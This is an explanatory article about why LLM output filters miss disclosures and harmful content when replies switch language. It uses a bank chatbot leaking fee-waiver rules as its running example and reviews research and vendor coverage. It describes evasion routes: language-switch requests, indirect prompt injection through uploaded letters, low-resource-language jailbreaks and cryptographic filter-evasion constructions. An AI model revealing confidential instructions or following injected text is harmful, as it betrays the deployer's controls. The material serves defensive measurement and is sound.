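# Language switching and output filters in language-model applications: why filters miss it, how to measure the gap and how to close it

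## How output filters work and what a change of language does to them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, can produce text that the company running them does not want to release, such as instructions for a crime, a customer's address or a confidential document. Many applications therefore include an output filter, a check that each reply must pass before it reaches the user or another program. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) noted that developers had trained and tested the leading filters mainly on English. The models they check write in dozens of languages, so a filter may block a sentence in English and pass a faithful translation of it.

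Language switching means getting a model to reply, wholly or partly, in a language other than the one developers tuned its filter for. Some people do this to get past the filter, but ordinary customers also do it when they ask for an answer in their own language.

### One request, from the developer's instructions to the user

For example, a bank might have an assistant that answers customers in English. The bank's developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before every conversation. When a customer complains about fees, these instructions allow the assistant to waive an overdraft fee once in twelve months for anyone who has held an account for three years, and a second time for anyone who threatens to leave. The prompt also forbids the model to disclose these rules, since a customer who knew them could get a waiver on demand.

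A customer writes to ask why the bank refused to refund a fee. The input filter checks the message and stops it if it breaks a policy. Otherwise the application combines the message with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents it has looked up, such as the customer's account record, and sends it all to the model, which writes a reply. The output filter then releases the reply, withholds it or replaces it with a stock refusal. The customer sees nothing until the filter has done this.

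Keeping the rules in the system prompt is already a weak design. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, lists the ten main risks for language-model applications. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, describes a very similar case, in which a banking chatbot's prompt contains the daily transaction limit and the maximum loan. OWASP advises developers never to treat the system prompt as a secret and to move sensitive material out of it. The bank could let ordinary code decide on each waiver and give the model only the outcome, so the model would have no rules to reveal. If the rules stay in the prompt, OWASP prefers an independent system that inspects the output, which for this bank is the output filter, to an instruction telling the model not to reveal them.

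### Five kinds of output filter

The simplest filters use word lists and patterns. Software searches the reply for listed words, or for a pattern such as sixteen digits in a row, and flags any match. The bank might list "fee waiver" and "waiver criteria".

A second kind of filter compares the reply with the secret text. It might flag any reply that shares eight consecutive words with the bank's rules, so nobody has to guess which phrases would reveal them.

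Personal-data detectors look for details such as names, addresses and account numbers. They usually combine pattern matching, which works well for account numbers, with a small model trained to recognize names from context.

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or forbidden and give a score for each category of forbidden content. Two well-known classifiers are OpenAI's Moderation service and Perspective API, which scores comments for abuse.

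A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to judge whether a request or reply breaks a policy. Shan and colleagues describe how one reaches a verdict, using a template they adapted from LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model. The application fills in the template with a description of the task, a list of forbidden categories, the text to judge and an instruction to begin the answer with "safe" or "unsafe". The guard model then computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next, and the software takes the most likely one as the decision. Shan and colleagues applied this to users' messages, but the same template works for replies.

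General-purpose classifiers and guard models come with categories such as violence or hate speech. None of these covers a sentence about overdraft fees, so the bank has to write its own category. Suppose it runs two filters, the eight-word match against the rules and a guard model with the bank's category, "discloses internal fee policy", in its template. Its staff have tried both on English replies and are satisfied with the results.

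If the same disclosure comes out in Spanish, the eight-word match finds nothing, because a Spanish sentence shares no run of eight words with an English document. The guard model may still recognise the content, depending on how much Spanish it learned and whether its training in judging content carries over. The bank can't tell from its English tests whether it will.

### Measuring a filter

Recall is the share of forbidden items that a filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

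- recall = forbidden replies flagged ÷ all forbidden replies
- miss rate = 1 − recall
- false-positive rate = harmless replies flagged ÷ all harmless replies

Suppose the bank tests the filter on 200 English replies that disclose the waiver rules and 1,000 that do not. The filter flags 180 of the first group and 20 of the second, so its recall is 90%, its miss rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 2%.

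Many filters give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more forbidden replies but also flags more harmless ones. With a guard model, the developer can set a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" instead of accepting whichever word, "safe" or "unsafe", is more likely. In both cases, the share of forbidden replies caught and the share of harmless replies flagged at a given threshold may differ between English and other languages.

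A single score across all languages hides this gap. If 95% of the forbidden replies in a test set are English, and the filter catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest, overall recall is still 86.5%. Averages also hide gaps in how harmless models' own replies are. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reworked published harmlessness scores for several older models in ten languages. One model averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in its worst language.

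Three terms describe the text that causes most trouble for filters. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Such languages have roughly 1.2 billion speakers in total. Code-switching is mixing two or more languages within one text, as many bilingual people do in conversation. Romanised text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script, like Hindi typed on an English keyboard. A reply can combine all three, in which case it has no single language.

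### Three ways the reply can change language

The simplest reason for a reply to change language is that the user asks for it. A customer may request Polish only because they read it more easily than English, but someone trying to get the waiver rules could make the same request in the same words.

The request can also come from text that the model has read. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user's own input changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, from indirect prompt injection, where outside material such as a web page or a file does so. If the bank's assistant summarises letters that customers upload, a line in a letter can affect the language of the summary. The model cannot reliably tell such a line from a real instruction. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, attributes this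 to the system prompt, the user's message and retrieved documents all reaching the model in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. OWASP adds that either type of injection can be unintentional, so whoever wrote the letter may not have been trying to manipulate the bank's assistant.

Or nobody asks, and the model slips into the wrong language by accident, which researchers call language confusion.

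An input filter can examine the customer's typed request, but it can examine the uploaded letter only if the developer has routed documents through it as well as messages. In the third case, the input contains nothing for the filter to find. All three replies pass through the output filter, so the output is the natural place to check language, even in an application that already screens its requests carefully.

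### The model's failure and the filter's failure

Before the waiver rules reach a customer in Spanish, two separate things have to go wrong. The model has to write them, and the filter has to fail to recognise them. For any one language,

leak rate = (share of attempts in which the model writes the content) × (share of those replies that the filter misses).

An invented example shows why a team should measure the model's failures and the filter's separately. In English, the model writes out the rules in 2% of attempts and the filter misses 10% of those replies, so 2 attempts in 1,000 succeed. In another language, the model writes them out in 6% of attempts and the filter misses 70% of those replies, so 42 in 1,000 succeed. Restoring the model to its English rate would cut that to 14, while restoring the filter to its English rate would cut it to 6. The team couldn't tell from the combined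 figure of 42 alone which repair would help more.

Different people also repair refusal training and output filters. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline forbidden requests, is mostly the work of the company that built the model, while the filter belongs to whoever runs the application. Refusal training covers things like weapons and fraud, and no model maker has trained a model to protect this bank's fee policy. Only a line in the system prompt, and perhaps a general tendency not to recite its instructions, keeps the model from revealing that policy. OWASP warns that even a model trained not to reveal its prompt will not always comply. When it announced its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) quoted the list's founder, Steve Wilson, on the need for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and for enforceable controls around it.

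Researchers have often confused a model's failure to refuse with a filter's failure to block, starting with one of the studies that first drew attention to the effect of switching languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported that translating unsafe requests raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-4 complied from under 1% to 79%, counting a request as successful if any of four low-resource languages worked. They described this as getting past GPT-4's "safety filter", but they scored whether GPT-4 engaged with the request or refused it, which measures the model's behaviour. Two years later, in a paper about filters that sit outside the model, Shan and colleagues cited the 79% as a case of translated prompts bypassing "existing guardrails". The figure doesn't show how often a separate output filter would have caught GPT-4's answers.

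Shan and colleagues' own experiment did test separate filters. LlamaGuard and OpenAI Moderation both caught a smaller share of unsafe requests across a set of Southeast Asian languages than in English. Because the experiment tested requests, the result applies directly to input filters and only by analogy to output filters. The analogy is reasonable, since the same guard model often checks both requests and replies. But a reply is usually longer than a request, is written by a model, and may be in a different language from the request.

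### How the problem came to notice

After 2023, research on safety in languages other than English grew, but research on safety in English grew faster. Yong, Ermis and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops. For 2020, they counted 6 safety papers on English alone and 1 that covered any other language. For 2024, they counted 118 and 35. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a recall figure in a filter's documentation may apply only to English if no language is mentioned. Among 24 highly ranked models with published system reports, 20 supported many languages, but the reports for only 5 described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

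Security guidance covers part of the problem. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list and gives nine example attack scenarios. In the last, "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack", an attacker uses several languages or encodes the instructions to evade filters and manipulate the model. This scenario covers malicious input, but not a harmless-looking request whose answer comes back in a language the output filter handles badly. A team that relied on the scenario alone could screen requests in many languages and still check replies only in English.

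OWASP released a new edition of its Top 10 in August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and none of the ten headings refers to language. The entry on system prompts is now called "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Respan, it now also covers policy text that an application retrieves from a knowledge base. The bank's waiver rules would therefore fall under it even if the developer moved them out of the prompt and had the assistant look them up.

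## Why a filter misses content in a language it was not tuned for

### Filters that compare characters

Suppose the bank's system prompt contains the sentence "Waive one overdraft fee every 12 months for customers who have held an account for 3 years." The eight-word match checks the reply for each of the ten runs of eight consecutive words in that sentence. If the model recites the rule in English, all ten match. The model might instead write, in Spanish, "Se perdona una comisión por descubierto cada 12 meses a los clientes con 3 años de antigüedad en la cuenta", and none would match. The two sentences share only "12" and "3", which are not adjacent in either, so even a two-word match would find nothing. A one-word match would catch the reply, but it would also flag every other reply that mentions a 12-month term or 3 working days.

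The bank's word list fails in the same way, since "fee waiver" doesn't appear in the Spanish sentence. Staff could translate the list, but they would have to guess how the model will phrase the rule in each language. In many languages, a word's form also changes with its role in the sentence. The Polish word for "fee", *opłata*, also appears as *opłaty*, *opłacie*, *opłatę* and *opłatą*.

Character matching works much better when the secret is a fixed string, such as a token, that stays the same in every language. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code in a system prompt and ran an automated attacker against nine defences. Only the configurations with an output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the prompt, held throughout, with no leaks in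 15,000 attacks. But Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, counted a leak only when the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, so a translated instruction would not have counted. The result is evidence that an output filter protects credentials, but not that it protects a fee policy, which can leak in translation.

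Only some parts of a personal-data detector work across languages. The privacy benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) finds US social security numbers by their three-two-four digit grouping and card numbers by a checksum. The checksum still works on translated text because card numbers stay the same, but the three-two-four pattern won't find a Spanish identity number, which has eight digits and a letter. The part of a detector that recognises names from the surrounding words must support the language of those words.

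A filter can also compare meanings by turning the reply and the secret into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar content. This helps across languages only if the embedding model learned to give translations similar embeddings. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) doubted in *PromptKeeper* that either word overlap or embedding similarity could reliably measure a partial leak, even without a change of language.

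### What classifiers and guard models learn from

A classifier or guard model usually starts as a language model that has learned Spanish from a large amount of general text. Developers then use labelled examples, most of them in English, to train it to judge content. It may therefore understand a Spanish sentence and still judge it badly.

The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes this problem in an input filter. In early tests, the filter missed translated harmful prompts at a rate well above the English rate. The developers attributed this to a lack of harmful training examples in those languages, not to the model being unable to reason in them. An early version of their fix created a new problem because they translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It then flagged the Chinese for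 "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. They eventually solved this by supplying both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Few languages have large collections of labelled examples written by native speakers, so developers usually translate English ones by machine. The models that translated data for the HaloGuard filter refused to translate some of the harmful examples, typically 5% to 20% per language and more in low-resource languages. This left the fewest harmful examples in the languages where they were most needed. A check for English refusal phrases missed one Swahili refusal, which was then labelled as a harmless example. In Yoruba, more than a quarter of one model's output was repetition.

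The developers also had a second model check whether each harmful example had kept its meaning in translation. In an Amharic pilot, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, leaving only filters for refusals and repetition.

Even a fluent translation can be a poor training example, because translation models tend to turn slang and fragments into formal prose, which is not how most people type. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) warns that translation may also lose harmful or culturally specific nuances, especially where translation tools are weakest. Its authors had to rely on their knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check their Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik data. Lost nuance probably matters less for the bank's filter than for one that looks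 for hate speech, because a rule about overdraft fees means much the same thing everywhere.

Translating text into English before classifying it only partly solves the problem. Upadhayay and Behzadan (*X-Guard*, 2025) suspected that existing translation models had seen too little harmful text to translate it well, so they trained one on such text. Their guard, which classifies the English translation, was still right only 70% of the time across 132 languages, compared with 97% on English originals.

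### Words split into fragments

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by joining the letter sequences that occur most often in a large collection of text. Most of that text is in Latin script, so a common English word gets its own token, while a word in another script may break into many tokens, some smaller than a single character.

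Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, compared token counts for parallel texts in 111 languages, using the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Odia, an Indian language, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. Hindi, although a high-resource language, needed over four times as many as English, and far more than many Latin-alphabet languages with less text.

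*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces part of the splitting to a defect in pre-tokenization, the step that cuts text into chunks before the vocabulary is applied. The defect affects scripts that write vowels as marks attached to consonants, as many Indian scripts do, and Arabic and Hebrew when they are written with vowel marks. Developers may mistake the defect for a shortage of data and spend money collecting more training text, which cannot fix it.

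The most predictable consequence for an output filter is that long replies no longer fit within its input limit. Most guard models accept 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. At the ratio Mehta and colleagues found, a reply of 300 tokens in English would take about 3,000 in Odia. If the application cuts off what doesn't fit, a guard with a 2,048-token limit would check about two thirds of the reply, even though the user would receive all of it.

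It is less clear whether fragmentation also makes a guard worse at understanding the text it does receive. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, found that more fragmentation was associated with worse text prediction in the 31 languages the models were trained on. The relationship reversed across a larger set of mostly languages the models had not been trained on. Fragmentation may therefore partly reflect how little training a model had in a language, rather than being a separate cause of failure.

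### Scores that shift while the threshold stays fixed

Suppose the bank's guard model scores English replies that disclose the waiver rules around 0.8 and harmless English replies around 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates them well. In another language, the two groups might score around 0.4 and 0.1. The guard still ranks disclosures above harmless replies, but nearly all the disclosures fall below 0.5 and pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 for that language would catch most of them. If both groups scored around 0.3, no threshold would separate them.

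AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, distinguishes these two cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5, whatever the threshold.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found something close to the first case inside three chat models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, then scored new prompts for harmfulness by how far they lay along that direction. In six low-resource languages, the models refused only 43.9% of harmful prompts, against 87.9% in the high-resource group. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, but harmful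 prompts scored lower than they did in the high-resource languages. One or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied that this comparison was too easy. Standard test sets pair harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions that also differ from them in length and phrasing. Balani and Panda showed that prompt length alone could separate one such pair of sets with an AUROC of 0.69. They then used XSTest, where the harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones and length was almost useless for telling them apart. They trained a simple classifier on a Qwen model's internal activity for the English prompts and applied it to translations into nine languages.

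With the easy harmless prompts, AUROC stayed above 0.97 in every language. With the look-alikes, it was 0.99 in French and 0.93 in Hindi, but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56, barely better than chance, in Amharic. A second model gave similar results. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally on a check of translation quality, but only Telugu fell sharply, so poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Languages that split into more fragments tended to lose more, but Hindi lost little despite being about as fragmented as Amharic in the Qwen model. With nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training data.

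Both experiments examined requests inside chat models, and neither measured a deployed filter. Guard models are also language models, so their scores could shift in the same way. Balani and Panda's objection matters more to the bank because its assistant constantly writes harmless look-alikes, such as "We have refunded your overdraft fee this time." If staff reset the Swahili threshold using unrelated replies about opening hours as their harmless examples, the filter could seem fixed but still fail to distinguish a refund notice from the refund policy.

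Developers often keep a filter's default threshold without checking it in any language. The usual default is 0.5, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Two of the guards it covers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, best balanced missed harm against false alarms at thresholds near 0.1. *AgentLeak* uses a similarity threshold of 0.72 to decide whether a reply reveals private data. That threshold was set on English examples, and the paper warns that deployments in several languages may need a different one.

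### Romanised and mixed text

A filter can miss romanised text even when it has resources for both languages. A Hindi word list in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, can't match Hindi typed in Latin letters, and an English list doesn't contain the words. Spelling varies too, so the word for "not" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. Training data often omits romanised text. For example, the instructions for translating HaloGuard's examples called for Devanagari, "never Romanized Hinglish".

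The effect of code-switching is harder to predict. The bank's assistant might tell a customer, "Aapki overdraft fee saal mein ek baar waive ho sakti hai" ("Your overdraft fee can be waived once a year"). The sentence is romanised Hindi with the banking terms left in English. A word list containing "overdraft fee" would catch it, but would also flag almost every harmless reply about overdrafts. The bank's actual entries, "fee waiver" and "waiver criteria", would miss it. A guard model would recognise a few English words, but "once a year", the detail that makes the reply a disclosure, is in Hindi.

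Upadhayay and Behzadan tested guards on 100 prompts that mixed languages such as Nepali, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B classified 62% correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. X-Guard, which translated each part separately, reached 83%. The prompts followed a known format that X-Guard was designed to detect, so its lead may be smaller in ordinary conversation, where people mix languages without planning to.

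### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared different kinds of filter on the same cases from two public test suites, HateCheck for English and Multilingual HateCheck for ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or validated the cases. About 140 cases per language were implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Roughly 900 per language were harmless look-alikes, such as replies that quote hate to condemn it. The Hindi cases were romanised.

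They ran five openly available systems:

- a word list drawn from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages
- a multilingual toxicity classifier with its threshold at 0.5
- two sizes of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training)
- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, trained in 17 languages that include all eleven in the test

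In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of implicit hate the system missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless look-alikes it flagged.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 100.0 / 4.3 | 51.7 / 43.9 | 49.7 / 43.4 | 63.4 / 28.7 | 15.9 / 69.0 |
| Dutch | 67.1 / 30.8 | 37.1 / 39.1 | 25.7 / 45.7 | 10.0 / 25.1 | 2.1 / 58.9 |
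| English | 60.7 / 52.7 | 42.1 / 51.8 | 15.0 / 41.3 | 8.6 / 26.2 | 0.7 / 60.7 |
| French | 73.6 / 21.1 | 54.3 / 41.9 | 25.0 / 42.0 | 12.1 / 30.3 | 5.0 / 63.0 |
| German | 83.4 / 30.6 | 40.0 / 51.8 | 33.1 / 49.9 | 15.9 / 31.0 | 5.5 / 65.4 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 100.0 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 57.7 | 72.1 / 22.7 | 77.1 / 19.9 | 40.0 / 56.7 |
| Italian | 75.0 / 32.5 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 24.3 / 49.0 | 11.4 / 26.1 | 1.4 / 59.1 |
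| Mandarin | 54.3 / 41.5 | 18.6 / 61.8 | 27.9 / 40.0 | 24.3 / 23.0 | 5.7 / 61.2 |
| Polish | 85.0 / 13.6 | 45.7 / 40.7 | 42.1 / 43.5 | 18.6 / 31.1 | 2.9 / 63.9 |
| Portuguese | 75.4 / 29.0 | 24.6 / 57.8 | 28.3 / 43.8 | 12.3 / 25.6 | 3.6 / 63.6 |
| Spanish | 62.9 / 36.5 | 29.3 / 55.7 | 19.3 / 48.9 | 9.3 / 30.5 | 4.3 / 63.5 |

The HurtLex word list missed 60.7% of implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so none could match the romanised cases. Even the English recall of 39.3% overstates how well the list detects hate, because most of what it caught contained the name of a group, such as "gay" or "black", and the same names caused it to flag harmless statements. The list flagged more text of every kind in languages it covered well, and almost nothing where its coverage was thin.

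The classifier is an example of threshold shift. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it missed more than half of the hateful cases in French and flagged more than half of the harmless ones in Portuguese. A separate threshold for each language would even out these errors but not remove them, because the classifier's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, where 0.5 is chance.

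The larger guard models did much better than the small Qwen3Guard in nine of the eleven languages. Average AUROC across those nine was 0.65 for the small model and 0.81 for both the 8B version and PolyGuard. In Arabic, AUROC was only slightly higher for the two larger models (0.59, compared with 0.55), and in romanised Hindi it was 0.54 for all three. The 8B model missed 8.6% of implicit hate in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi.

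In those last two languages, the 8B model missed more hate than the small one and flagged fewer harmless cases. It flagged less overall but wasn't much better at telling the two groups apart. PolyGuard flagged more in Arabic. It missed only 15.9% of the hate but flagged 69% of the harmless cases, and its AUROC was the same as the 8B model's. A team that compared only the two miss rates would wrongly conclude that PolyGuard was far better at telling hate from harmless text in Arabic.

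Sabadin and colleagues did not test why Arabic and romanised Hindi gained so little, so any explanation is inference. For Hindi, the most likely explanation is the script. Even a larger model can't learn a way of writing that its training examples hardly contain. Sabadin and colleagues note that the training data for both families of guard relied substantially on machine translation from English, and translation software normally writes Hindi in Devanagari. PolyGuard may therefore have trained on plenty of Hindi but little romanised Hindi. The classifier missed only 18.6% of the romanised Hindi hate, which Sabadin and colleagues take as a sign that the problem lies in particular systems and not in the language. But it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases, so much of its recall came from flagging too readily.

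Arabic is harder to explain, because the test cases were in the usual script and PolyGuard had trained on the language. Qwen models can judge some Arabic, since in Balani and Panda's experiment a classifier reading a Qwen model's internal activity separated harmful Arabic requests from look-alikes with an AUROC of 0.96. But those requests were translated from English, like much of the guards' training data. The Arabic hate cases were not translated, and they may express hostility in ways that seldom appear in text translated from English. They may also be harder than the cases in other languages, since the test suites are not translations of one another. Native speakers still separated them well, with 86% accuracy averaged over the two groups.

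Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of that human standard. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

Sabadin and colleagues caution that they tested the guard models on moderating hate speech, though the developers built them to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy. Each case went in as a user's request, so none of the percentages is a miss rate for model replies, including replies about overdraft fees. The cases were also short and built from templates. All three authors have roles at a company that develops systems for detecting online harm and would benefit if buyers accepted their argument, although they released their code and the output for every case. None of the eleven languages is low-resource by their definition,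 so they expect the real disparities to be wider.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

An output filter runs on every reply, so developers usually choose one that is smaller and cheaper than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, add that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of who makes sure the filter itself behaves. But a weaker filter may be unable to judge some of the text the model can write. For example, the model may write good Telugu while the filter handles the language poorly.

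Ball and colleagues proved a version of this for input filters. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that are quick to create but can't be opened without a set amount of computation. They construct a model that finds a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, takes the time needed to open it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

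Their theorem on output filters is stronger because it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The construction hides the harmful content in a puzzle that no practical filter has time to solve, so a more capable filter does not guarantee safety either.

These theorems show that such models can exist, assuming the cryptography is sound. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, and the proof doesn't involve natural languages. They also observe that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Anyone who knows Spanish can easily recognise the bank's rule in Spanish, but no amount of extra computation would help a filter that can't interpret the language.

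An earlier result by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, comes closer to translation because it covers any reversible way of rewriting a text. They reasoned that if a text is forbidden, a rewritten version should also be forbidden when the reader knows how to reverse the rewriting. Any harmless-looking reply could be a forbidden text rewritten in a way the user knows how to reverse. A filter that doesn't know which rewritings the user knows can't rule this out, so it would have to block every reply to guarantee that no forbidden content gets through. The proof assumes that the model can carry out whatever rewriting the user specifies, but Glukhov and colleagues concede that real models often can't do this accurately.

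Translation into Spanish is roughly a rewriting of this kind, but it isn't secret, because the filter's developer can obtain Spanish text, Spanish speakers and translation software as easily as the user can. The theorem applies fully to a private code agreed between the user and the model, but much less to a language with millions of speakers. It also concerns perfect filtering, so it can't be used to predict how often a real filter will miss a Spanish disclosure.

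Under this theory, the gap between English and other languages need not be permanent, although a filter that closed it would still be vulnerable to coded text. In practice, the capability argument is weak because it treats capability as a single quantity. Sabadin and colleagues' larger guards were far more capable than the small one in Polish but no more capable in romanised Hindi. If the bank replaced its guard with a larger one, it would have to test each language separately to see whether the filter had improved.

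## Listing which languages each filter covers

Before running any tests, the bank can look up which languages each filter's maker says it covers. It can record these claims in a table with one row for each filter and one column for each language the model can write.

The table needs a column for each language the model can write, including those the bank doesn't mean to offer. The bank's assistant serves customers in English, but the model will write Spanish or Polish if someone asks. The model maker's list of languages is a starting point, and the assistant's logs may show others. Romanised Hindi needs its own column, because a guard that handles Hindi well in Devanagari may do badly with it in Latin letters. A final column, "any other language", is for languages the team didn't think of.

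Each filter needs its own row, even if the bank buys several from one vendor as a single product.

### Six filters in one product

Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running language models, includes a set of filters called Guardrails. Some of these filters come in two versions, a Classic tier and a newer Standard tier. The table below shows the number of entries in the language lists that AWS publishes for each filter.

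| Filter | What it looks for | Classic tier | Standard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | harmful content and prompt attacks | 3 | 84 |
| Denied topics | subjects the developer defines | 3 | 100 |
| Contextual grounding checks | statements that the source documents don't support | 3 | 84 |
| Sensitive information filters | personal data | 17 (no tiers) | 17 (no tiers) |
| Word filters | listed words | 3 (no tiers) | 3 (no tiers) |
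| Automated Reasoning checks | incorrect factual claims | 1 (no tiers) | 1 (no tiers) |

Most of these counts come from AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Every filter with a count of three covers English, French and Spanish, and a filter with a count of one covers US English. The longer lists count some languages twice, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters, so a list of 84 entries covers somewhat fewer than 84 languages.

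A team that moves from Classic to Standard expands its content filters' coverage from 3 language entries to 84, but its word filters still cover only 3. AWS warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported."

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which languages the grounding checks cover. The general language page lists three. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a Standard tier that covers the same languages as the Standard content filters. The general page doesn't mention tiers, so it is probably out of date. A team filling in its table should check each filter's page as well as the general one.

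### Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

*What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested most of its models: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Three features work only in English. One detects known texts such as song lyrics, another checks replies against source documents, and the third, the standard version of custom categories, lets developers train the filter on their own categories. According to Microsoft's product FAQ, however, developers can try custom categories in other languages with their own examples, although the feature works well only in English.

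The bank's category, "discloses internal fee policy", would have to be one of these custom categories. On Bedrock it would be a denied topic, which has the longest language list of any filter in the product, while on Azure it would fall under a filter with one of the shortest lists. The bank could learn very little about its category's coverage on either product from the total number of languages the vendor advertises.

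Google sells a similar service called Model Armor. As of June 2025, Google had tested its filters for harmful content and prompt injection in nine languages, Microsoft's eight plus Korean, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google says both filters can work in other languages, but quality might vary. The personal-data filter's coverage depends on which types of data the developer selects, according to Google Cloud's 2025 *Model Armor overview*. The filter's basic mode offers six types, including US social security and taxpayer numbers, and the overview describes it as mainly meant for the US. A bank with Spanish customers would need the advanced mode to look for Spanish identity numbers.

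OpenAI's current guide to the Moderation service doesn't name the languages it supports. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists only one version of the model, from September 2024. The release announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), reports a test in 40 languages. The new model scored 42% higher overall than the old one and improved in 98% of the languages, which would be 39 of the 40. The largest gain was in Telugu, where the score rose 6.4-fold.

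Gains like these are hard to turn into a table entry. OpenAI measured them in AUPRC, which summarises how well a filter catches forbidden texts without flagging harmless ones across all thresholds, and has a maximum of 1. A score that rose to 6.4 times its starting value must therefore have started below about 0.16, but it could have gone from 0.15 to 0.96 or from 0.05 to 0.32. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June 2026, gives a separate AUPRC for each of 13 harm categories, from 0.637 to 0.950, but no score for any individual language.

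Language coverage is beside the point for the bank's fee rules in any case, because none of OpenAI's categories concerns confidential policies.

### What "supported", "tested" and "tuned" mean

Vendors use words like "supported" differently. AWS calls a language "supported" if it tested the underlying model in that language but did not tune it for that language, and "optimized and supported" if it did both. Of the 84 entries for the Standard content filters, 17 are labeled "optimized and supported" and 67 only "supported". AWS does not explain what its tuning involved, but tuning usually means further training on examples in the language.

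Microsoft uses "supported" more loosely. Its language table marks 8 languages as "specially trained" and about 100 more as only "supported", including a row for "Unknown language". Nobody can test a filter in an unknown language, so here the label may mean little more than that the service accepts the text and returns a score. If the bank copied "supported" from both vendors into its table, the two cells would look the same but rest on different evidence.

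Even the strongest of these labels does not include the filter's recall in that language. A vendor can test a filter in a language, find that it misses 40% of forbidden texts, and truthfully list the language as tested. None of the language lists gives a minimum result that the filter had to achieve in a language before it was listed. Training a filter in a language does not guarantee good results either. PolyGuard did badly in romanised Hindi although its developers had trained it in Hindi.

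The labels also omit false-positive rates. Microsoft warns that both detection accuracy and false-positive rates may vary outside its eight languages. A vendor's tests cover only the vendor's own categories. A guard tuned to detect violence in Spanish may fail to detect fee rules in Spanish, which no one has tested it on.
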